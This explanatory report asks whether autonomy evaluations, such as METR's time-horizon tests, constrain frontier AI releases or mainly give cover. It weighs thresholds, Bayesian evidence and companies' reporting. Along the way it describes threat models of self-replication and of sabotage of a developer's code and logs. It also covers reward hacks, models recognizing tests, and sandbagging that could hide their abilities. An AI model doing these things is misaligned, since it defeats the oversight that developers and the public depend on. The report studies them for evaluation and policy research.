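# Whether autonomy evaluations constrain AI releases or mainly legitimize them

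## What do autonomy evaluations test, and how are they meant to affect a release?

An autonomy evaluation tests how much an AI model can do on its own over a long task. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests before releasing a new model, and sometimes let outside researchers run their own. Most of the tasks are computer work, such as repairing software, training a small model or breaking into a practice system. The concern is that a model able to do days of skilled work unattended might also keep itself running against its owners' wishes, or help build its successors faster than people can check them.

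Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, a report or a halt. When a company concludes that a new model has not reached a threshold, it publishes that finding, usually in the system card (the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards), and the policy then places no further restrictions on the model's release. Critics think such findings mostly help companies justify releases. Defenders think that real limits will depend on the tests and on the institutions developing around them.

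Much of the outside testing comes from one nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, and became a separate organization in late 2023. METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence about the capabilities of advanced AI systems", their risks and the safeguards against them, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It also says that it prototyped the idea of tying a company's safeguards to measured capability, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. METR therefore helped design the kind of policy that its own tests support. In a progress report, METR (2025) wrote that its research would feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking. Donations fund most of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a good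 deal of free model access from them.

### The threats behind the tests

The early worry was that a model could replicate itself. To do so, it would have to get money or computing power, install a copy of itself on a machine that its developer does not control, and keep the copy running. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations, and the earliest, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, dealt with this threat. Each step is fairly ordinary computer work, so tests of such work are relevant to the threat. A model that cannot set up a server without help is very unlikely to copy itself onto one. Passing every task is much weaker evidence that a model can replicate itself, because the real work is messier and people would be trying to stop it.

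The sabotage risk involves models used inside the company that made them. A model that writes most of a developer's code has many chances to plant a flaw, weaken a safety test or tamper with the logs of its own behavior. METR treats this as two problems. The first is whether the model has goals that its developers did not intend, and whether training has merely suppressed the evidence of them. The second is whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. An autonomy evaluation helps with the second problem, because hiding damage takes skill, but it helps little with the first.

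By 2026 evaluators had shifted much of their attention to automated AI research. If models do most of the work of improving models, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it tried to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

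Sabotage and automated research can both happen before a model is released, or if it is never released. A company can withhold a model from customers while thousands of copies work on its own research. A rule about public release would not restrict that use, so a threshold for these threats has to cover internal use as well.

### How a test runs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-documented procedure. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of each action. They tune the scaffold on a small group of practice tasks, because a poor one makes a model look weaker than it is. They then test the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. It makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process, and a program scores the results.

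That comes to about a thousand attempts, which in theory take a day but in practice take at least one to two weeks. Infrastructure breaks, and some tasks need repair. Reviewers must look for reward hacks, attempts in which the model got a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious cases, and several people check them.

To make scores interpretable, METR measures how hard each task is by how long it takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a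 suite of 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert.

These people also start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. The tasks are cleaner than most paid work, too, with clear instructions and an answer that a machine can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

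### What a time horizon means

METR condenses all this into one number per model, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model can run unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A made-up example shows how to calculate a model's time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds in 24 of 30 attempts (80 percent) at tasks that take a person half an hour, and in 6 of 30 attempts (20 percent) at eight-hour tasks. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 in favor to 4 to 1 against as the task length doubles four times. If each doubling reduces the odds by the same factor, it halves them. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favor at one hour and even at two hours, so the 50 percent time horizon is two hours.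 The 80 percent horizon is only half an hour, and it is the better guide for anyone who needs the work done reliably.

METR's original method does this for all the tasks at once. It fits a curve of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are numbers that the fit supplies for each model. The horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals one half, which works out at 2 to the power α/β. In the made-up case, with *t* in hours, α and β are both about 0.69 and the answer is again two hours.

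Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ quite a bit in difficulty for a model, so real results are less smooth than the curve. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

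The longest time horizon of any public model was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original graph showed horizons doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of November 20, 2026, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast but getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take a person far longer, because the earlier ones had become too easy for the models. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

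Models did less well on the update's tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Judgment matters a great deal for automated AI research, because researchers have to choose what to work on.

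Time horizons are better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the trend seems robust but the level is less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of ten hours could mean anything from about 4 hours to 23. Nguyen and Fithian add that equal multiples do not represent equal progress. Tasks of two minutes and of thirty minutes are about equally hard for models, so going from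 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Who does the assessing

Three different activities are called evaluation, and they deserve different amounts of trust. The first is the company's own testing. Its staff have the most access, including to versions of the model that nobody outside will see, but they work for the firm that wants to sell the model. Their results go into the system card.

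In an outside evaluation, another organization runs its own tests on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had access through Anthropic's API for ten business days. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Twelve of the fifteen evaluations on METR's list were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

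In an outside review of a company's argument, the reviewer reads a document, such as a risk report, in which the company explains why it thinks its models are safe enough. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion, and may never run the model. A good reviewer can catch a bad inference that testing would not expose, but the review depends heavily on what the company chooses to show.

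METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further than any of these, because Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal records. According to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evidence included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public material, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

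### From a result to a decision

Autonomy evaluations are meant to affect a release in four steps. Someone tests the model. The company then compares the result with its threshold, adds safeguards or delays the release if the model has reached the threshold, and publishes what it found. Different kinds of obligation apply to these steps.

Testing began as a voluntary practice. Companies test because their own frameworks commit them to it, and outside evaluators work under agreements that set how long they have, what they may see and who can change the write-up. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks.

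The company itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can seldom do so by checking one number against another. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a dramatic acceleration of progress, and no time horizon translates directly into that, so Anthropic has to argue from the scores to a conclusion. Outside evaluators often don't take part in this step. METR stated that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

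The consequences of the comparison are also voluntary in origin. They do sometimes follow as described, at least for dangers other than autonomy. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra protections after it could not rule out that they might help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI had no proof of danger but treated its failure to show safety as sufficient reason to act.

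Companies used to choose whether to publish, while outside evaluators' contracts governed what they could publish. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The promises in these frameworks, including those about safeguards, now have legal force. But each company, not the law, sets the capability level at which a release must stop, and the company can change that level later if it publishes the revised framework with its reasons.

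## What evidence would tell a constraint from a cover?

Critics and defenders disagree about what would have happened without the tests, which nobody can observe directly. An evaluation constrains a release if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner, more widely or with weaker safeguards. It gives cover if the release would otherwise have met more resistance, or if a rule restricting such releases would have been more likely.

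Evaluations do not constrain companies that would have added the same safeguards anyway, for instance because they feared lawsuits. Nor do they legitimize a release if nobody with the power to stop it paid attention to the findings. An evaluation can also do both. A test might lead a company to block questions about biological weapons, and the published result might then persuade a legislator to drop a bill.

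Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise the first safety frameworks and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, describes both effects at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he credits the policy with making the company's models harder to jailbreak (to trick into giving forbidden help). He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because the old policy would have required a pause at the higher thresholds. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He has a stake in reporting both the benefit and the pressure, since he helped devise such policies and used the pressure to argue for replacing the old one.

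### An experiment on polluting factories

No one has randomly assigned AI companies to face evaluations, but economists have run a similar experiment with factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) reports a trial with 473 of these plants. In the trial, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers re-measured a fifth of the assigned auditors' readings, and in the second year those who were accurate earned a bonus.

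Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just under the limit, when only 19 percent were. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and plants cut their pollution. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could close them.

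Outside audits therefore gave cover under one set of incentives and constrained plants under another. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and were more accurate in the group with the new incentives, so the difference did not come from some auditors being honest and others dishonest. METR takes no money from AI companies, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat. But the companies still control access to their models, and for most of the time since 2023 no regulator could stop a release because of a bad result.

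### Why a run of releases proves little

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift belief between two rival hypotheses:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{constraint})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{cover})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The rule needs hypotheses that exclude each other, so this section uses narrow versions for a single company. The constraint hypothesis is that the company usually acts on its policy when a model reaches a threshold, and the cover hypothesis is that it usually releases the model anyway. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

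If a model really is below the threshold, the company will release it whether evaluations constrain its releases or mainly legitimize them. Each such release has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who started at even odds between the two hypotheses should still be at even odds after any number of them.

Now suppose a model reaches a threshold. A hold is any delay, restriction or stronger safeguard that the company adopts because of the finding. If the chance of a hold is 0.8 under constraint and 0.1 under cover, then the chance of a release without a hold is 0.2 under constraint and 0.9 under cover, a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. One such release would lower the probability of constraint from 50 percent to 18 percent. A hold has a likelihood ratio of 8 and would instead raise the probability from 50 percent to 89 percent.

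Outsiders seldom know whether a model was really below the threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws, but with a better scaffold it exploited 71 percent with one attempt at each and all of them with several. The companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), adds that the usual method of watching for weaker precursor abilities works only if those appear well before the dangerous ones.

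So a below-threshold finding may be wrong, and the company may or may not realize it. Suppose that for each release there is a 5 percent chance that the model had reached the threshold and the company could tell. Ten releases without a hold would then lower the probability of constraint from 50 percent to 41 percent, which isn't much. If the chance were 30 percent per release, the same ten would lower it to 8 percent. The record from the years when models were clearly weak is therefore nearly worthless for this question, and the record from the years when they were close to the thresholds is valuable. (The sums treat each release as separate evidence. Ten decisions by the same managers under the same policy should count for somewhat less.)

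Even a scrupulous company would have released an unsafe model if it could not tell that the model was unsafe. For the same reason, a long and careful system card does little to show whether evaluations constrain releases. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked about one such card whether a company that had wrongly convinced itself a deceptive model was safe would not have published something very similar.

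### Observations that discriminate

Useful evidence comes from situations in which the two hypotheses predict different behavior.

| What to look at | Expected if evaluations constrain | Expected if they mainly give cover |
|---|---|---|
| A model at or near a threshold | A delay, narrower access or new safeguards, even when results are unclear | Release on schedule, with unclear results counted as "below" |
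| Thresholds as models approach them | They stay where they were or become easier to check | They rise, become vaguer or lose their consequences |
| An objection from an outside evaluator | The company changes the model, the safeguards or the date | The company changes the wording or nothing |
| Debates about new rules | Officials cite findings as grounds for rules | Companies or officials cite findings as grounds against them |
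| Laws that reuse the methods | A result has consequences the company cannot waive | The company still decides what a result means |

These observations are generally stronger evidence of a constraint when the company gave up more. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company looking only for cover would have used that doubt as a reason not to activate the safeguards. But Anthropic still released the model, and a delay that cost months of revenue would be much stronger evidence.

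A long pause may also never happen. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will slow down substantially on its own because of such a policy, and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. If he is right, the chance of a long pause is close to zero under both hypotheses, so its absence is almost no evidence for either. A realistic version of the constraint hypothesis predicts added safeguards, restricted access and short delays.

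It is easier to check whether thresholds move, because the documents are public. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent of which weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Google DeepMind dropped the figure and the dates in the next version, while announcing that it had "sharpened" the capability levels.

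That seems to count against the constraint hypothesis, though less than the headline figure suggests. The 75 percent covers commitments of every kind, leaves out 173 new ones, and does not show that thresholds moved because models were getting close to them. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Some changes also strengthened oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in its corporate structure, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

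Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a better test, because the timing is known. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the next threshold under the old policy was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had committed to developing a case, at that threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and dropped its commitments to produce such a case and to pause. By Karnofsky's account, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

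A threshold that rises and loses its consequences as models approach it is what the cover hypothesis predicts. Anthropic had also already benefited from its earlier promise. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

Karnofsky makes the serious reply that the old consequences were so severe that they discouraged honest findings. Williams and Freund accept that this incentive existed. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be quicker to declare that a model has reached a threshold, because less is at stake. Such a declaration would be good evidence of candor but weaker evidence of constraint, since the company would have given up less by making it.

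A threshold must also be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed it. Otherwise they can't check whether crossing it affected the company's decision to release the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can justify how fast it deploys while claiming to be about as careful as its competitors.

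Outside objections have changed some releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems before release and that developers then addressed them. This is modest evidence of constraint, because a company that intends to release a model has its own reasons to fix a known flaw. A harder test is how the company responds to an objection it would rather not have heard.

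Political uses of findings are harder to interpret, because companies resist rules for many reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) opposed an earlier California bill as premature and duplicative of federal efforts, but a business lobby could argue that without any evaluation. OpenAI (2025) came closer to using evaluations as cover when it urged California to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements, but it cited its plan to sign the European Union's code of practice rather than a test result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded another common argument, that the evidence of danger was too limited to justify regulation. A series of below-threshold findings could directly support that argument. The strongest evidence of cover would be an official who supported a rule but opposed it after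 reading such a finding.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), learning about fairly modest voluntary programs to reduce pollution made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Twelve AI developers now publish safety frameworks, so the AI industry is not far from that condition. But the experiments studied voluntary programs, not test results, which can also be bad. According to *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, three state lawmakers called for an independently verified agreement to pace AI development after agents attacked another company's systems and as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its "critical" cybersecurity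 threshold. Abdu and Jacobs note that evaluations serve at once as marketing, as tools of governance and as evidence for or against regulation.

Laws that reuse the methods would support the defenders' longer-term argument. Williams and Freund consider company frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Karnofsky, who wanted this to happen, concedes that regulation has come nowhere near requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. A law that requires a company to have a policy is some evidence of institutional gain, but a law that stops a release after a bad result would be much stronger evidence.

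### Evidence that stays hidden

The public record leaves out part of both effects because they don't always appear as a hold on a release. If a company has not announced a release date, outsiders can't see it slip. Engineers may also build safeguards long before a test requires them. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's researchers prioritized the filters that now protect its models largely because the policy required robustness. Staff who want to loosen a safeguard often hear that they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

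Cover can be as hard to see as constraint. An evaluator may soften a critical report or never publish it, and a legislator reassured by evaluations may never write a bill. If evaluators published nine favorable reports and withheld three critical ones, readers would see only the favorable ones.

Hidden holds weaken the earlier calculation. Suppose outsiders learn of only half of them. When a model reaches a threshold and no hold is visible, the likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. This lowers the probability of constraint from 50 percent to 39 percent, whereas it would fall to 18 percent if every hold were public. Companies probably hide pressure on evaluators more often than they hide holds, though. A company may not want its rivals to know about a delay, but it can gain goodwill by announcing that it held a model back for safety. It has no reason to announce that it pressed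 an evaluator to soften a report. Staff testimony, court filings and the contracts between companies and evaluators are therefore more useful evidence than another system card.

### Adding up the effects

Even a complete record of both effects would leave open whether evaluations had done more good than harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from an AI model by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each does, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. The same subtraction works here, with a world without evaluations as the baseline:

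$$\text{net benefit} = H - F + I$$

*H* is the harm that holds prevent. *F* is the harm from releases that someone would have stopped if a finding had not been falsely reassuring. *I* is the harm that later rules and institutions prevent because evaluations existed. It is negative if evaluations make those rules less likely.

In a made-up example with arbitrary units of harm, two holds avoid 5 units each, so *H* is 10. Each of 30 releases has a 2 percent chance of a false reassurance that causes 20 units of harm, so *F* is 12. These two terms nearly cancel. Suppose also that binding rules would avoid 200 units. If evaluations raise the chance of getting those rules by 10 percentage points, *I* is 20 and the net benefit is 18. If evaluations lower that chance by 10 points, *I* is −20 and the net harm is 22.

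The institutional term determines the sign in this example because a rule would cover every company and every later model, while a hold affects one release. It is also the least understood term. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give reason to fear that it is negative. So does Leicht's argument, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, that each time an ordinary release follows an alarming result, everyone learns to ignore the next one. Leicht thinks wider use of evaluations could make matters worse as long as the results have no consequences. The laws that borrow from company frameworks suggest that the term is positive.

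False reassurance matters more as models approach the thresholds. In the favorable version of the example, raising the chance of a harmful false reassurance from 2 to 5 percent per release eliminates the benefit. Timing also matters, because *I* includes only the harm that rules take effect early enough to prevent.

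## Why do critics say that "below threshold" findings give cover?

Critics have good evidence that companies claim more than their tests support. They have much less evidence that the claims changed what anyone did.

Some critics use the term "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", for safety work that makes a company look more careful than it is. One participant in a forum discussion, *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, complained that safetywashing is "all over the place". The term obscures the difference between a weak test and a persuasive one, since a test can be useless without fooling anybody.

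### What a failed test shows

When a model fails a test, the company infers that the model lacks the ability. GPT-4 Turbo became much better at hacking when it was given a better scaffold, which shows how wrong that inference can be. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for autonomy than for misuse. Testers can rule out misuse if they are better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model, but to rule out harm from a model acting on its own, they would have to find every ability the model itself could use.

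The inference also depends on the choice of task. *Declare and Justify* points out that a failure is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous thing could also pass the test. Suppose a model is tested on whether it can rent a server and install a copy of itself there. A model that fails might still be able to break into a machine that somebody else has already set up. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

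The policy researcher Luca Righetti takes nearly the opposite view of failed tests, according to a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*. He thinks a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, and that passes are harder to interpret. A model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon.

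Both views can be right, depending on how hard the test is. When a test is far easier than the dangerous task, a model's failure is very reassuring, though a pass would mean little. That was roughly the situation in 2023, when models struggled with the simplest steps of copying themselves. As models pass the easy tests, evaluators have to use harder ones, and a narrow failure on a hard test is much less reassuring.

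Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and none of them turns up a problem. The likelihood ratio between "dangerous" and "acceptable" is then

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

where *q*₁ is the chance that one trial exposes a problem in a dangerous model, and *q*₀ is the same chance for an acceptable one. Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable model half as often, a clean sheet has a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the model 50 percent likely to be dangerous should now think it 44 percent likely. If the rates are ten times higher, the same clean sheet brings the figure down to 7 percent.

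Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, since they work for common harms, though they fall orders of magnitude short for rare ones. A test that sharply separates the two kinds of model is also far more informative than a long one that doesn't. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a single clean trial lowers the probability from 50 percent to 10 percent.

Autonomy tests ought to resemble that sharper kind, since a model that can do a two-day programming job will usually do it when asked. But the trials aren't independent. A poor scaffold affects all six of METR's attempts at a task, and a model that deliberately underperforms can do so on every task. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a capable model would fail everything for one of these reasons. Then the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, however many tasks the testers add, and someone who started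 out 50 percent confident that the model was capable can't drop below about 17 percent.

A model can underperform selectively only if it can recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. If shown one of each, the models would pick out the evaluation 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family, and stronger models have come out since. The experiment measured whether models can recognize evaluations when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

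*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the worry. A model that notices every distinction its evaluator notices can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested, so tests can't establish an upper limit on its ability unless it cooperates. Trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't help, although an evaluator that notices more distinctions might. If a model misses some of the distinctions its evaluator notices, exhaustive testing will reveal that. The argument is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which also matter most. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, by Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, argues that evaluators should plan for models that understand their situation and reason strategically about it.

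This evidence shows that evaluations are weak, but the more widely people know that, the less it supports the claim that evaluations give cover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Britain's AI Security Institute has written that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. An official who has read either document has little reason to take a "below threshold" finding as proof that a model is safe.

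Evaluators have sometimes acted on these doubts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. An evaluator trying to provide cover would have published the model's good behavior without mentioning this problem.

### What companies wrote about their results

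If tests can't rule out an ability, a company that says its model lacks it has to explain why it thinks so. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluations published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies mostly didn't explain why their models' results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. Explanations were most lacking for biological weapons and hacking.

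For example, OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said models were nearing the maximum score on one, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold. It didn't explain how it knew o3 was still below that threshold, or what score would have led it to conclude otherwise.

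Stein-Perlman's example from AI research concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and got a score of 0.24. Its score for an older model, Sonnet 3.6, was 0.21, but METR had already got 0.51 from that model on the same part. Anthropic therefore found a tiny improvement between the two models, while its score for the older one was less than half of METR's.

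Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why. Google DeepMind went further and changed its method. It had reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, counting one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. The second figure is more relevant to risk because a real user can usually try several times and keep the best result. Readers of the first report would not have known how much the number of attempts affected the score.

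*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that Meta had summed up its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in one sentence, reporting no "meaningful uplift". DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. The paper praised OpenAI's report on its o1 model for comparing versions with and without safeguards. Most companies didn't make this comparison, and outside evaluators mostly tested only the versions with safeguards, which can make a model that refuses a task look like one that can't do it.

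There are reasonable arguments for discounting strong scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that a task precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to train for, so benchmarks can overstate what a model can do in the real world. A reader of Stein-Perlman's review defended the companies' high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that existing tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, so even a model that does very well on them may be of limited use for anything dangerous.

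That may well be true, but a company that holds this view can explain it in its report by naming the missing ability and the result that would show the model had acquired it. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company reached its judgment through careful thought or because it was convenient.

The reviews help the critics' case more than the inference argument does, because they show that companies published conclusions the reported evidence didn't support. But they don't show that anyone relied on those conclusions. Stein-Perlman himself didn't expect the results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much, and he couldn't really see how they helped governments either. If he was right that hardly anyone used the reports, they can't have provided much cover.

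### Who has to prove what

Tests usually leave some doubt, and when they do, the company usually releases the model. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a writer named Akash called this a dangerous precedent in the essay *Shifting the burden of proof*. Akash argued that companies should have to show that their models are safe, as drug makers must, because the possible harm is far greater than the benefit of having a safe model a few years sooner. Akash also argued that tests might never become good enough to detect every danger, and that developers are better placed than outside auditors to produce the evidence because they have more money, expertise and access.

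Gabriel Alfour goes further in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026). Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. He argues that when leading experts warn of extinction and can't agree on how likely it is, companies should have to stop until they can prove that their research won't cause it. In his view, evaluators who look for danger in one model at a time accept that development continues by default, which he calls "a complete reversal of the burden of proof".

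*Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper, describes what the alternative might look like. It borrows from nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. It proposes that regulators set similar limits for AI, and gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for widespread loss of control. Developers would have to support their case with evidence about a model's behavior, internal workings and training. But the paper concedes that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen such a case.

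That concession supports the most common objection to Akash's proposal. In the replies to the essay on LessWrong, where it was titled *Reframing the burden of proof*, one commenter wrote that its most obvious reading was a ban on all AI development, since nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The commenter also feared a looser version, in which a company satisfies some government office with a six-thousand-page document that has little to do with safety. Another commenter preferred the term "burden of evidence" and expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had spent a certain amount on looking for problems and had found none, which sounds very much like a system card.

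Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and tests expose six of those. If companies may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they release 94, including four dangerous ones. Now suppose companies must instead make a convincing case that a model is safe, and can do so for half of the safe models and, mistakenly, for one dangerous one. They then release 46 models, including that dangerous one. The stricter rule stops three more dangerous releases but also blocks 45 safe ones, so it is worth having if a dangerous release does more than 15 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Akash and Alfour are thinking about extinction, so for them the stricter rule is clearly worth having, though people who expect ordinary accidents might weigh the harms and benefits differently.

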